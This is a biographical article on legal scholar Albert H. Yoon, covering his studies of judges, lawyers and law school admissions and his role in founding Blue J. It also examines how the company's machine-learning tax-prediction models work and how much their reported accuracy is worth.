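# Albert H. Yoon: empirical legal scholar and co-founder of Blue J

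## Education, academic posts and affiliations

Albert H. Yoon is a legal scholar and political scientist at the University of Toronto, where he holds the Michael J. Trebilcock Chair in Law and Economics. He also co-founded Blue J, a Toronto company that sells AI software for tax research. His older line of research uses statistics to study legal institutions: when judges leave the bench, who writes their opinions, and how much a lawyer's ability matters to the client. A newer line, on AI in law, first appears in his own list of publications in 2016, the year he helped start Blue J.

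Empirical legal studies is research that uses data to test claims about law and legal institutions. Law and economics is the study of how legal rules and institutions change people's incentives and behaviour. Early on, Yoon took up one of its typical questions, whether a cap on damages changes how patients and doctors litigate. Machine learning is a set of methods by which a program finds patterns in past examples and uses them to judge new ones. A large language model is a machine-learning system that learns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents.

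### Training in law and political science

The fullest record of Yoon's career is his curriculum vitae, updated in April 2023 (Yoon, 2023). He earned a bachelor's degree in English and political science from Yale in 1991, with distinction in political science. After a year as a project planner at New York Cares, a volunteer organisation, he spent seven years at Stanford, finishing a law degree in 1998 and a doctorate in political science in 1999. While there, he was senior articles editor of the *Stanford Law Review*, twice held a law and economics fellowship, and consulted for the criminal justice division of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The RAND work led to a 1996 report with Peter Greenwood on how Congress came to write the sentencing provisions of the 1994 federal crime bill.

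John Ferejohn supervised Yoon's dissertation, which the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Albert Hyun Yoon* lists as *Beyond the median: Understanding the lower federal appointments process*. It is about how the president nominates and the Senate confirms judges to the US federal courts below the Supreme Court. The "median" is presumably the median legislator, who decides the outcome in the simplest models of majority voting. These models order legislators from left to right, and a president need only find a nominee whom the middle one will accept. "Beyond" suggests that Yoon found this too simple for the lower courts. Stanford's department nominated the dissertation for the American Political Science Association's dissertation prize.

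The value of Yoon's double training is clearest in two papers on the end of a judge's career. Federal judges who hold office under Article III of the US Constitution serve for life, so they choose when to leave, and their departure gives the president and Senate a seat to fill. Some scholars had concluded that politics largely drives this choice, for example that judges wait for a friendly president. A lawyer would also consider the pension, which has its own qualifying rules. In *Pensions, Politics, and Judicial Tenure*, Yoon (2006) compared the two explanations using year-by-year data on turnover from 1869 to 2002. He found that judges had increasingly timed their departure from active service to when they qualified for the pension, while political and institutional factors appeared to have little influence.

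Yoon's earlier paper, *As You Like It* (2005), had already described behaviour that the pension does not explain. A judge with enough years of service can retire on full salary for life, so anyone who keeps working after that point is in effect working for no extra pay. Yet the overwhelming majority keep working, first as active judges and then as senior judges, a semi-retired status in which they still hear cases. Together, the papers distinguish the decision to give up the seat from the decision to stop hearing cases. The pension rules help explain when judges give up the seat, but something other than money must explain why they keep hearing cases. This work required Yoon to know the retirement rules in detail and to draw on political scientists' theories of strategic behaviour and the statistics to test them.

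### From Northwestern to Toronto

After completing his two Stanford degrees, Yoon clerked in 1998–99 for Judge R. Guy Cole Jr. of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in Columbus, Ohio. Clerks, who help judges with research and drafting, usually for a year, became a recurring subject of his later research. From 1999 to 2001, before his first teaching post, he held a Robert Wood Johnson fellowship in health policy at the University of California, Berkeley. His early articles also dealt with health policy, and include a 2001 study of damage caps in medical malpractice litigation in the South and a 2004 study of mandatory arbitration in malpractice cases in the West.

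Northwestern University hired him in 2001 as an assistant professor of law, promoted him to associate professor in 2004 and made him a full professor a year later. He also had a courtesy appointment in political science. He was away a good deal, with a fellowship year at Princeton in 2003–04 and a semester at New York University in the fall of 2004. In the fall of 2006 he visited the University of Toronto, and in 2008 he moved there for good. The first academic year of the new job overlapped with a stay as visiting scholar at the Russell Sage Foundation in New York, a funder of social science. (The Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation's *Albert Yoon* puts that stay in the Northwestern period, but the CV dates it to 2008–09.)

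Toronto appointed him as an associate professor, one rank below his previous post, and promoted him in 2011. His CV gives no reason for the lower title. In 2016 he received the Trebilcock Chair, an endowed professorship named after Michael Trebilcock, a Toronto law and economics scholar. Yoon had worked with Trebilcock on a survey of people's need for civil legal help in Ontario, and that year the two published a study of criminal case outcomes in Canada. Yoon was associate dean for research and curriculum from 2018 to 2020. As of 2023 he taught legal ethics, business organizations, civil procedure, torts, and law and economics, none of which is a technology course.

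The year 2016 also brought the founding of Blue J, and in December a prize from the law firm Clifford Chance at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference, for work with two Toronto colleagues. Most of his other honours come from his academic fields:

- In 2007 he and David Abrams won the Ronald H. Coase Prize for the best paper in law and economics, for a study of criminal defence lawyers. In the same year he became an elected member of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that works to clarify and restate American law. The American Law Institute's *Albert H. Yoon* gives his areas of expertise as torts, political law, corporate law and the federal courts.
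- From 2019 to 2022 he sat on the boards of the American Law and Economics Association and the Society for Empirical Legal Studies, and in 2022 the latter made him a fellow.
- Also in 2022 the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation chose him as one of five fellows for a three-year cycle on "Global Economies". The fellows' task, according to the University of Toronto's *Albert Yoon named 2022 Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation Fellow*, was to mentor a group of 13 doctoral scholars and engage them in ideas outside their own training. The foundation now counts him among its alumni.

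The record for the years since is thinner and slightly inconsistent. A February 2023 version of Yoon's CV listed a visit to Tel Aviv University scheduled for 2024 (Yoon, 2023). By April, the CV no longer included that visit but listed a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2023 and a short course at the University of Virginia, "scheduled" for 2024–25. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Albert Yoon*, as of May 2026, confirms the Harvard visit and gives his title there as George Francis Brownell Visiting Professor of Law. It does not mention Virginia, so that course is best treated as a plan.

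The same profile lists no academic post or honour after Harvard, but it does give his current role as Senior Academic Advisor at Blue J. He encourages tax faculty in North America and the United Kingdom to adopt the product and helps guide the company's research and product strategy. He therefore writes about legal AI while working for a company that sells it, which is relevant to readers of his later articles.

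### Regular co-authors

Yoon writes with other people more often than not, and four names keep coming back in the April 2023 publication list.

Yoon has co-written ten works since 2003 with Tracey George, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. More than half are about who the judges are and how courts organise their work. These include studies of chief judges (2008), the demographics of state judges (2017) and, with Christina Boyd, the growing authority of magistrate judges, who assist the federal trial courts and do not have life tenure (2022). Yoon and George also studied the job market for new law professors and, with Mitu Gulati, gender and credentials among lawyers who handle mergers and acquisitions.

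Yoon has written five articles with Jeffrey Rosenthal, a University of Toronto statistician. In four of them, published in 2011 and 2013, they use statistics on writing style to study who actually wrote the opinions of the US Supreme Court, the Supreme Court of Canada and Frank Easterbrook, a well-known appeals judge. One of these appeared in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, where law professors don't usually publish. The fifth article, also written with Michael Bailey, compares ways of calculating student grades.

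Anthony Niblett, a colleague on the Toronto law faculty and another co-founder of Blue J, also appears on ten titles and is the only regular co-author in both strands. He and Yoon alone wrote four of them, on dissent among judges (2015), how courts choose the precedents they cite (2016), the unexpected effects of wider access to the courts (2017) and, in a chapter, AI and constitutional law. The other six add Benjamin Alarie, who holds the Osler Chair in Business Law at Toronto and is the founder and chief executive of Blue J, according to the Creative Destruction Lab's *Benjamin Alarie*. They cover predicting tax rulings with machine learning, the effects of computers on legal research and the future of the legal profession. Alarie and Yoon also wrote a paper on AI and private ordering without Niblett, and all seven of their joint titles on the list concern law and technology.

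Yoon's AI work has roots in his stylistic research with Rosenthal, which treated judicial opinions as data some five years before Blue J was founded. In 2018 he, Kawin Ethayarajh and Andrew Green published a machine-learning study of judicial decisions that cite no precedent, which Yoon lists under judicial behaviour rather than technology. A 2017 grant from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation went to Yoon, Alarie, Niblett and Rosenthal together, so his groups of co-authors overlapped at least once.

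(Anyone who counts titles in the list should watch for one oddity. A 2016 article on "The Post-Modern Lawyer" and another on "Cognitive Computing" have the same journal, volume and page numbers, and are almost certainly one article under two names.)

### The Vector and Schwartz Reisman institutes

The evidence links Yoon to one of Toronto's two well-known AI institutes, the Vector Institute, though the link may not be current.

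Vector is an independent, not-for-profit corporation for AI research in Toronto. It opened in 2017 with money from the federal and provincial governments and from industry sponsors, according to the University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Institute Names U of G Engineering Prof Research Director* (2022). Vector does not employ its faculty affiliates, who keep their main posts at universities and hospitals across Ontario. It gives them access to a research community, computing resources, events and contacts with the sponsors.

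In December 2020 the Vector Institute named 72 faculty affiliates for two-year terms, including Yoon, Alarie and Niblett (*Vector welcomes 2020 cohort of Faculty Affiliates*, 2020). The cohort included both new and returning members, so Yoon's affiliation may have begun earlier. He was not among the 29 new affiliates, including Rosenthal, that the institute announced in 2019 (Vector Institute, 2019), but he gave a talk there in November of that year.

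Yoon was a Vector Institute affiliate in December 2020 and described himself as one in April 2023. A two-year term from December 2020 would have expired at the end of 2022, but both versions of his 2023 CV still list the affiliation. Either Vector renewed the appointment or he had not yet removed the line. A later Vector announcement, which looks ahead to applications in January 2026, lists Rosenthal but none of the three Blue J founders. This is weak evidence that Yoon has left, because the announcement gives a total of 106 affiliates but lists only about ninety. His 2026 Toronto profile does not mention Vector either. It is unclear whether he is still an affiliate.

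There is no such starting point for the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which neither 2023 CV mentions. The institute is a research centre within the University of Toronto, founded in 2019 with a gift from the entrepreneurs Gerry Schwartz and Heather Reisman. According to its *Who We Are*, it works to deepen understanding of technologies and societies. It has so far concentrated on AI. Yoon is not on the list of "Members" in the institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021), but that list covers only the Council of Deans, the university officials who approve the institute's strategy and budget, so his absence is no evidence either way about a research affiliation.

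Three lists of researchers from the Schwartz Reisman Institute do not include Yoon. *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates announced for 2024* names ten people, and *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates and postdocs announced for 2025* names eight. In November 2026, *Our Community* listed Alarie as a faculty affiliate but did not list Yoon or Niblett. Yoon may have been affiliated with the institute in its first years, before these lists, but no document from that time shows it.

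## Studies of judges, lawyers and law students

Most of Yoon's empirical studies face one of two obstacles. In some, the subject cannot be observed directly. For example, nobody outside a judge's chambers sees who drafts an opinion. In others, people sort themselves, so that strong cases go to strong lawyers and a simple comparison of results is misleading. The studies are interesting largely for how he and his co-authors try to overcome these obstacles, and how far they succeed.

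### When federal judges leave the bench

According to Confirmation Tales' *Judicial Retirements and Judicial Vacancies*, a federal judge who wants to leave active service has three options: resign without a judicial pension, retire fully with one, or take senior status. The last two depend on the Rule of 80, which requires a judge to be at least 65, to have served at least ten years, and to have an age and years of service that add up to 80 or more. A judge appointed at 50 qualifies at 65, and one appointed at 58 qualifies at 69.

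This rule helps researchers separate financial motives from political ones, because the qualifying date depends on a judge's age and appointment, not on who is president. If pensions drive departures, judges should leave around that date under any administration, but if politics does, they should leave more often when the president is from the same party as the one who appointed them. Older work supported the political explanation. *Do Lower Court Judges Time Their Decisions to Take Senior Status* (2025), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a 1995 paper by James Spriggs and Paul Wahlbeck, which found that appeals judges from 1893 to 1991 retired at significantly higher rates when the president came from the party that had appointed them.

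Yoon first addressed the question in a 2003 article on the tenure of lower-court judges between 1945 and 2000. In his 2006 study, which used yearly data back to 1869, he firmly favored pensions over politics as the explanation for when judges leave. The main objection is that annual totals do not distinguish a judge who hurries out just before an election from one who happens to leave that spring. Chen, in *The Disavowal of Decisionism in American Law*, counted departures by quarter relative to elections and argues that annual analyses had missed the political timing. By that count, politically motivated exits have grown and make up 14% of retirements since 1975.

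These findings conflict less than they seem to. If politics explains about one departure in seven, something else must explain the rest, and the pension is the obvious candidate. The pension could also set the earliest date at which a judge will consider leaving, while politics determines the month. But Yoon's data end in 2002, and the pattern may have changed since then. Bloomberg Law's *It's Time to Abandon or Closely Monitor Judicial Life Tenure* reports that more than 80% of the judges who took senior status during Donald Trump's first term were Republican appointees. How strongly this suggests political timing depends on what share of the judges then eligible were Republican appointees.

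### Who writes Supreme Court opinions

Each US Supreme Court justice has up to four law clerks, mostly recent graduates who stay for a single term. Many anecdotes describe how much of the opinion writing clerks do. In *Judicial Ghostwriting*, Rosenthal and Yoon (2011) looked for evidence in the text of the opinions.

They counted 63 function words, which are common words such as *the*, *with*, *such* and *which* whose frequency depends much more on a writer's habits than on the subject. The 63 were nearly all of a list that two statisticians had drawn up in the 1960s to work out who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*. They reasoned that a justice who writes alone would use these words at a steadier rate than one who relies on a changing group of clerks.

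For each opinion $i$ and function word $j$, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times the word appears, and $m_{ij}$ the number to expect if the justice used it at the same rate in every opinion. All other words together count as one more "word". For a justice with $K$ opinions, the variability score adds up the following over every opinion and every word:

$$V=\frac{1}{63(K-1)}\sum_{i,j}\frac{(n_{ij}-m_{ij})^2}{m_{ij}}.$$

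If a justice normally uses *such* 2.5 times per thousand words, a 4,000-word opinion should contain it 10 times. An opinion that uses it 16 times adds 6²/10, or 3.6, to the sum. Text that a computer generates at random, with constant word rates, scores about 1.

Every justice scored well above 1. The table lists some of the scores alongside what historians, former clerks or the judges themselves have reported about the drafting. It includes two appeals judges, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, whom Rosenthal and Yoon used as a check because both were known to write their own opinions.

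| Judge | V score | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wendell Holmes | 1.78 | Wrote in longhand |
| Frank Easterbrook | 2.42 | Writes nearly all his opinions |
| Richard Posner | 2.60 | Wrote his own drafts |
| William Rehnquist | 3.01 | Clerks wrote almost all first drafts |
| Antonin Scalia | 3.08 | Drafted his own |
| Thurgood Marshall | 3.33 | Relied heavily on clerks |
| Harry Blackmun | 3.70 | Gave clerks unusual control |
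| Sandra Day O'Connor | 3.85 | Little on record |

The scores at the ends of the table fit the theory, but those in the middle don't. Rehnquist confirmed that his clerks wrote the first drafts, yet he scores slightly lower than Scalia. Marshall's score is also unremarkable for his time. Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledge that a low score may mean that the justice writes alone, edits closely, or has clerks who are good mimics, and that a high one may just mean that the justice's own style varies. *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions* (Rosenthal and Yoon 2011), the technical companion paper, tests the score on books. Mill's *On Liberty* and the *Communist Manifesto* each scored about 1.8, and mixing them raised the score to 2.4, as it should. But *War and Peace*, which has a single author, scored 2.7.

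The formula also gives longer opinions higher scores, even when the same person writes them. It corrects for length only if a writer's rates for each word are constant, and the scores show that they are not. If a justice's rate for a word shifts a little from case to case, the gap between actual and expected counts grows with the length of the opinion. The formula squares this gap, and dividing by the expected count only partly offsets the growth. The book test seems to show this effect. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which Rosenthal and Yoon left in whole chapters, scored 3.0, while the single-author works they cut into 2,000-word pieces mostly scored around 2.

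This matters most for their historical claim. The Court's overall score rose from 2.59 under Chief Justice Taft in the 1920s to 3.59 under Chief Justice Roberts, climbing steadily from 1950, when clerks began to draft opinions. Over the same period the average opinion grew from 1,851 words to 4,261, so length may explain some, perhaps much, of the rise. Posner and Easterbrook also write much shorter opinions than most recent justices. The trend is therefore weaker evidence of ghostwriting than it first appears, though length can't explain everything, since Clarence Thomas writes shorter opinions than Scalia and scores higher (3.70).

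The results are easier to trust for a different task, telling justices apart. Rosenthal and Yoon fitted a linear model to the word frequencies of two justices, leaving out one opinion at a time, and used it to predict who had signed the omitted opinion. There are 72 such tests for the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005, comparing each justice's opinions with each colleague's. The model was right at least 70% of the time in 68 of them and more than 90% of the time in 30. It correctly identified 94% of Stephen Breyer's opinions when the alternative was Ruth Bader Ginsburg, but only 40% of Thomas's when the alternative was O'Connor, which is worse than chance. Small habits help distinguish the justices. For example, Kennedy uses *now* more than twice as often as Scalia, and *such* less than half as often. So even if clerks do much of the drafting, most justices' opinions keep a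 recognisable style.

The study also bears on the debate over life tenure. If ageing justices handed more of their writing to clerks, their scores should rise after 65. O'Connor's score rose from 3.61 to 4.33, but other justices' scores fell, and Rosenthal and Yoon found no general trend.

### Whether the lawyer matters

A famous defence lawyer may win because of skill, or because people with winnable cases seek out famous lawyers. Controlling for the charge and the defendant's record only partly separates these explanations, because lawyers and clients know things about a case that no dataset contains. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007), which won the Coase Prize, avoids this problem by studying an office where lawyers and clients do not choose each other.

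The public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, gets nearly all its cases from Las Vegas. In the 1980s, one of its inexperienced lawyers represented Roberto Miranda, who was sentenced to death. Nevada's supreme court overturned the conviction in 1996, Miranda sued, and the county eventually settled for $5 million. The county also commissioned a critical review of the office, which afterwards began to assign felony cases at random. A team chief assigns lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, and the court fills each date with cases as they come in. Lawyers are therefore scheduled before anyone knows the defendant or the charge, and they normally keep a case to the end.

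Over many cases, each lawyer should get about the same mix of easy and hard ones, so differences in average results larger than chance would produce reflect the lawyers. Abrams and Yoon had data on 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases opened from 2003 to 2005. They checked whether some lawyers had drawn more men, older defendants or black defendants than chance would explain, and found no significant imbalance, though the imbalance by race was fairly close to significant (p = 0.098). About 39% of the defendants served time, and the average sentence, counting those who got none, was about seven months.

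Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of one at the 10th. The article gives two figures for the difference in sentence length between the same two groups, 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 in the results. The smaller figure seems to be a mistake, because it is also the estimated effect of ten years' experience. The larger one probably overstates the gap in ability, since a lawyer has only about 156 cases on average and a few very long sentences can shift a lawyer's mean. Abrams and Yoon's tests rule out luck as the whole explanation for the differences between lawyers (p < 0.001), but luck may still explain part of them.

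A lawyer with eleven years in the office obtained sentences that were on average 1.2 months, or 17%, shorter than those obtained by a lawyer with one year. Plea bargaining may explain part of the difference, because far fewer than 5% of the office's felony cases go to trial. Clients of lawyers with ten more years of experience were 3.7 percentage points less likely to plead guilty to the original charge.

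The office assigns cases at random, but its veterans are the lawyers who stayed. Abrams and Yoon point out that if weaker lawyers quit early, the 17% difference partly reflects which lawyers stayed, and that if the best ones leave for better jobs, the true benefit of experience is larger.

Hiring also complicates their other findings. The rank of a lawyer's law school made no significant difference to sentences, but the office may hire graduates of lower-ranked schools only if they are impressive in other ways. Hispanic lawyers obtained sentences up to 26% shorter than their black or white colleagues did. Their advantage was greatest with Hispanic clients, perhaps because of a shared language, but they also obtained shorter sentences for other clients. Abrams and Yoon suggest that the office may attract unusually able Hispanic lawyers.

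In a follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), Abrams and Yoon found that adding the lawyer's identity to a model of sentence length doubled the model's explanatory power. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) use the same approach in a large Texas county where courts appoint lawyers for misdemeanours almost at random. They estimate how much each lawyer adds to the chance of a dismissal.

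### What judges think of the lawyers before them

Of the more than fifty public defender offices that Abrams and Yoon contacted, the overwhelming majority did not assign lawyers at random. *What Judges Think of the Quality of Legal Representation* (2011), by Posner and Yoon, used judges' views to assess the profession as a whole. The collaboration was unusual because Posner was himself a sitting federal judge.

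They surveyed 666 judges in 2008. They drew 456 names at random from 834 active federal trial and appeals judges, and 52% replied. They reached state judges by e-mail through professional associations, and 37% replied. The state sample is weaker because it covers only judges with ties to these associations and heavily overrepresents Kentucky's trial judges. Judges rated lawyers on a five-point scale from poor to excellent and answered questions about how they and juries respond when one side has the better lawyer.

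Judges saw significant disparities between the two sides in 20% to 40% of the criminal cases they heard. Federal judges rated public defenders about as highly as prosecutors, and both well above private lawyers, whether court-appointed or hired by defendants. State judges also thought well of prosecutors, but preferred hired lawyers to public defenders. Sentencing data offer some support for the federal judges' ranking. A footnote in the article, reproduced on the blog Federal Tax Crimes (2011), cites research in which clients of federal public defenders received sentences about eight months shorter than clients of court-appointed lawyers did.

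Disparities were greater still in civil cases. Judges rated commercial and intellectual property lawyers highest and immigration and family lawyers lowest. Federal judges said that the better lawyers were consistently on one side in immigration and civil rights cases. Posner and Yoon attribute many of these disparities to the litigants' resources, which fits the pattern, since companies with a lot at stake can pay for good lawyers and most immigrants cannot.

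These opinions deserve some caution, because judges see briefs and courtroom performances but not the negotiations in which most criminal cases end. The Las Vegas results suggest that experienced lawyers may do some of their most valuable work in those negotiations, and a lawyer who gets a charge reduced there may make little impression on a judge. The answers about judges and juries deserve even more caution. Most judges said that they do extra research to make up for a weak lawyer, and that jurors tend to favour the side with the better one. That may be true, but it is also what judges would like to believe about themselves, and the survey did not compare their answers with their decisions.

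### The mismatch debate

The finding that law school rank made no clear difference in Las Vegas bears on a more heated question about how selective schools affect students who needed an admissions preference to get in. According to the mismatch hypothesis, attending such a school can harm these students because they fall behind classmates with much stronger preparation and learn less than they would at a school where most students had grades and test scores similar to theirs.

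In *A Systemic Analysis of Affirmative Action in American Law Schools* (2004), Richard Sander concluded that racial preferences lead more black law students to drop out and fewer to pass the bar exam, which graduates must pass to practise. If he is right, affirmative action may reduce the number of black lawyers. Several critics challenged his statistics, and Abrams and Yoon list half a dozen replies in a footnote. One critic, Daniel Ho, wrote that Sander "misapplies basic principles of causal inference".

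To test the hypothesis, one would like to know how the same student would have done at a less selective school. Nobody can observe that, so Rothstein and Yoon (2008), in *Affirmative Action in Law School Admissions*, needed stand-ins. They used data on students who entered law school in 1991 and made two comparisons:

- They compared students with the same entering grades and test scores at more and less selective schools. This probably makes selective schools look too good, because those schools also pick students for strengths that the data don't show.
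- They compared black students with white students who had the same grades and scores and who, without a preference, mostly attended less selective schools. This probably makes selective schools look too bad, because black students may face other disadvantages that have nothing to do with mismatch.

Since the two comparisons err in opposite directions, the true effect should lie between their estimates. Neither gave evidence of mismatch in jobs after law school, or in graduation and bar passage among black students with moderate or strong credentials. Any harm was among black students with the weakest credentials, for whom the comparisons are unreliable. Many of them would not have got into any law school without preferences, and the few white students with similar scores who did get in presumably had other strengths.

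Rothstein and Yoon also simulated admissions without regard to race. In the simulation, the number of black law students fell dramatically, especially at the most selective schools. Some of those who remained would pass the bar because they were no longer mismatched, but many more who could have succeeded would not have been admitted. The net result was far fewer black lawyers.

Sander replies that the exception is too large to set aside, because a large share of black law students fall into the group with the weakest credentials. He has a point about bar passage, since a harm confined to that group could still affect many people. But this isn't enough to support the larger claim that preferences reduce the number of black lawyers. That would require more students to fail because of mismatch than become lawyers only because a school admitted them, and Rothstein and Yoon's simulation suggests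 the opposite.

### Decisions that cite no precedent

In their 2018 machine-learning study, Yoon, Ethayarajh and Green examined decisions that cite no earlier rulings. Such decisions are puzzling in legal systems where judges normally justify a ruling by pointing to earlier ones. Researchers also can't trace the court's reasoning through its citations, as they often do with other decisions.

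## Blue J: from predicting rulings to AI tax research

Yoon's study of decisions without precedents used machine learning to describe what courts had already done. Blue J began with a more practical aim, legal prediction, or estimating how a court would decide a given set of facts. Its main product today, a chatbot that answers tax questions, works quite differently.

### Founding and Yoon's part in it

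Alarie told Toronto Life's *Torontonians who are shaking up the tech sector* that he and his co-founders already had the idea when he judged a student competition using IBM's Watson AI system. He then taught a course on tax law and computer science, which ended with a "clunky prototype". Alarie, Niblett and Yoon each put in a little money and worked evenings and weekends. Brett Janssen, a former IBM software developer, moved from Australia to become chief technical officer. Alarie calls Janssen the first hire, but *The Future of Law is here* (Haikara, 2021) and *AI tax research platform Blue J raises $176-million USD Series E* (Riehl, 2026) describe him as a co-founder.

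All three accounts date the company to 2015, but Yoon's CV dates his role from 2016. The project may have started before the business did. In July 2016, Niblett described the company as still in beta testing, according to Etopia News (2016).

Yoon's contribution is harder to trace than Alarie's. Alarie runs the company and wrote its regular column of predictions in the journal *Tax Notes*, usually with Blue J staff. Yoon was a founder and early investor, wrote academic papers about the method with Alarie and Niblett, and is now the company's Senior Academic Advisor. It is unclear whether he designed any part of the software.

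The three professors published "Using Machine Learning to Predict Outcomes in Tax Law" in the *Canadian Business Law Journal* in 2016. In *Data Analytics and Tax Law*, Alarie, Niblett and Yoon (2019) considered who else could use such methods. A tax agency could direct its limited staff towards the taxpayers least likely to comply, and so collect more of what people owe. Governments could use data to bring tax rules closer to their purpose, and taxpayers could estimate their liability where the law is vague. The professors deliberately looked beyond accountants and other tax practitioners, who became Blue J's customers.

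### How the predictor worked

A legal rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves it to later judgment. Tax law has many standards. For example, whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor depends on a mix of facts, none of which is decisive alone. Alarie (2018), in *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1*, argued that machine learning can find hidden patterns in how courts have decided such questions. It helps that many of these questions have only two possible answers, as Alarie pointed out elsewhere in the series.

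Griffin and Alarie (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code*, describe how Blue J built its models. From choosing a question to giving a user an answer, the process ran as follows:

1. The company chose a question on which courts weigh many facts and no clear rule decides.
2. Its legal researchers read the past rulings and turned each into structured data, recording the facts and the outcome.
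3. Its data scientists trained several models on most of these cases and tested them on the rest. They looked for a model that predicted well and also made sense to lawyers.
4. A user answered 20 to 30 questions about a client's situation.
5. The software returned the likely outcome with a confidence level.

After release, staff added new rulings and looked into any that the model got wrong. The 2016 beta version drew on 600 Canadian cases about employees and contractors. An accountant who used the later tax product, Tax Foresight, said in CPA Canada's *How AI can predict tax outcomes* (2018) that it cut his research time by at least half.

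Users could also change one answer and see how the forecast changed. Blue J's *Beyond Predictions* demonstrates this with a US penalty on people responsible for a business's unpaid payroll taxes, using a model trained on more than 400 rulings. In its example, a company president signs cheques and tax returns, approves the payroll, and learns late that someone has hidden a tax problem. The model predicts that he will be penalised. If he never approves the payroll, it narrowly predicts no penalty. If he still doesn't approve the payroll but can hire, fire and sign financial contracts, a penalty becomes likely again.

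Blue J's models also allowed one fact to change the weight of another, which a checklist giving each fact a fixed number of points could not do. For example, setting premiums by actuarial methods normally helps show that a company is a genuine insurer, but it counted for less in the model when the money flowed in a circle between insurer and insured.

### The Cross Refined Coal appeal

Blue J's best-documented forecast is about Cross Refined Coal, a company that was certain to lose money before tax. AJG Coal formed Cross to earn a tax credit that Congress had created for refined coal, which burns more cleanly than raw coal. AJG brought in subsidiaries of Fidelity and Schneider Electric as investors. Cross bought coal from a power utility, refined it and sold it back for 75 cents a ton less than it had paid, so only the credit made the business profitable.

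The IRS, the US tax authority, decided that Cross was not a genuine partnership and that only AJG could claim the credits. The Tax Court ruled for Cross, and the IRS appealed. The question was whether the three members really intended to carry on a business together and share its profits or losses.

Blue J's model for this question drew on 169 decisions from 1949 to 2021. It used 30 kinds of facts, such as whether the members shared profits, whether any of them could limit their losses, and whether a contribution was really a loan. In June 2021, two months after the court heard the case, Blue J predicted with 90% confidence that the appeal would fail.

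In *Tax Credits That Bond a Partnership*, Griffin and Alarie (2022) later tested the model on variations of the facts, all with clear evidence of profit sharing. The model estimated an 88% chance of a genuine partnership if no member could limit its losses. The estimate was 78% if a member could limit its losses and had done so, and if a contribution counted as debt. It fell to 60% if that contribution was also neither necessary nor valuable to the business.

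The appeals court ruled for Cross on 5 August 2022. Its opinion, reprinted in Tax Notes' *D.C. Circuit Affirms LLC Was a Bona Fide Coal Partnership* (2022), holds that partners may legitimately pursue a profit that exists only after tax, especially when Congress created the credit to encourage that activity. The court also found that Fidelity and Schneider took real risks. They paid their share of the costs during two long shutdowns and earned $14.25 million in credits over four years, compared with a best-case forecast of $105 million over ten. Fidelity's right to recover part of its investment did not change the result, which fits the small weight the model gave to such protection.

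Blue J's forecast, published more than a year ahead, was correct. But one correct forecast is little evidence that 90% was the right level of confidence, since a 60% forecast would also have been correct. The result was also more likely from the start, because Cross had already won in the Tax Court and the appeals court could overturn findings of fact only if convinced of a serious mistake.

The main dispute was over whether the law requires a partnership to expect a profit before tax. The model predicted that the IRS would probably lose if the credits counted as profit, but the user apparently had to specify whether they did.

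### How much 90% accuracy is worth

Alarie told Toronto Life that the software was right about 90% of the time. In January 2022, Griffin and Alarie wrote that its predictions agreed with the courts 94.7% of the time on average, and at least 90% of the time for every US model on the platform. The value of such figures depends on how often an outcome occurs overall (the base rate), because someone who always guessed that outcome would be right that often.

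Suppose 100 taxpayers go to court over some question and 85 of them lose. Someone who always predicts that the taxpayer will lose, without reading any of the cases, is right 85% of the time. Software with 90% accuracy makes 10 mistakes instead of 15, which is a modest gain. It could even reach 90% by correctly predicting 84 of the 85 losses but only 6 of the 15 wins. If only 50 of the taxpayers had lost, the same guesser would make 50 mistakes, and 90% accuracy would be a much larger gain.

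Some of Blue J's questions are at least as lopsided as the first case. People sometimes try to have a related person or company taxed on income they earned themselves. Griffin and Alarie report that, among 297 rulings on such arrangements, taxpayers won only 5.8% of those about income from services. Always predicting that the taxpayer would lose these service-income cases would therefore be right about 94% of the time, almost exactly Blue J's average across all its questions. For a client whose facts resembled those of one losing taxpayer, the software put the chance of failure at more than 94%, but an adviser could have got nearly the same number from the share of past cases that taxpayers lost.

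A small test of Employment Foresight, the company's employment law product, is more persuasive. Blue J's *Amendments to Ontario's ESA* reports 36 correct predictions (90%) in 40 Canadian cases from 2016 and 2017 that the program had not seen before. The workers were employees in 28 of the cases, so always guessing "employee" would have scored 70%. The software also correctly classified most of the workers who were not employees. The paper lists only three of the four misses it reports, all with confidence levels below 70%. With only 40 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

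Even a test on unseen cases is easier than predicting the outcome for a client. Blue J's researchers took the facts from rulings, where a judge has already decided which witnesses to believe and may have stressed the facts that support the result. A client who is planning a transaction or preparing for trial doesn't yet know what facts a court will find. Alarie (2023), in *The Rise of the Robotic Tax Analyst*, says that the models predict from assumed facts.

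The same article reviews the ten *Tax Notes* columns of 2022. Eight made predictions, of which six had proved right and two were still pending. That is a good record, but the columnists chose the cases, and some columns appeared after the ruling. Blue J had forecast at least two of those results in 2021, including Cross Refined Coal.

### What decided cases leave out

Tax disputes that reach court are not a random sample. The IRS has little reason to challenge an arrangement that is plainly lawful, and a taxpayer with a hopeless case will often settle. A model trained on rulings therefore learns mainly from disputes that both sides thought worth litigating. The low success rate for shifting income to someone else is based on arrangements that the IRS challenged, and may be far too low an estimate for those it left alone.

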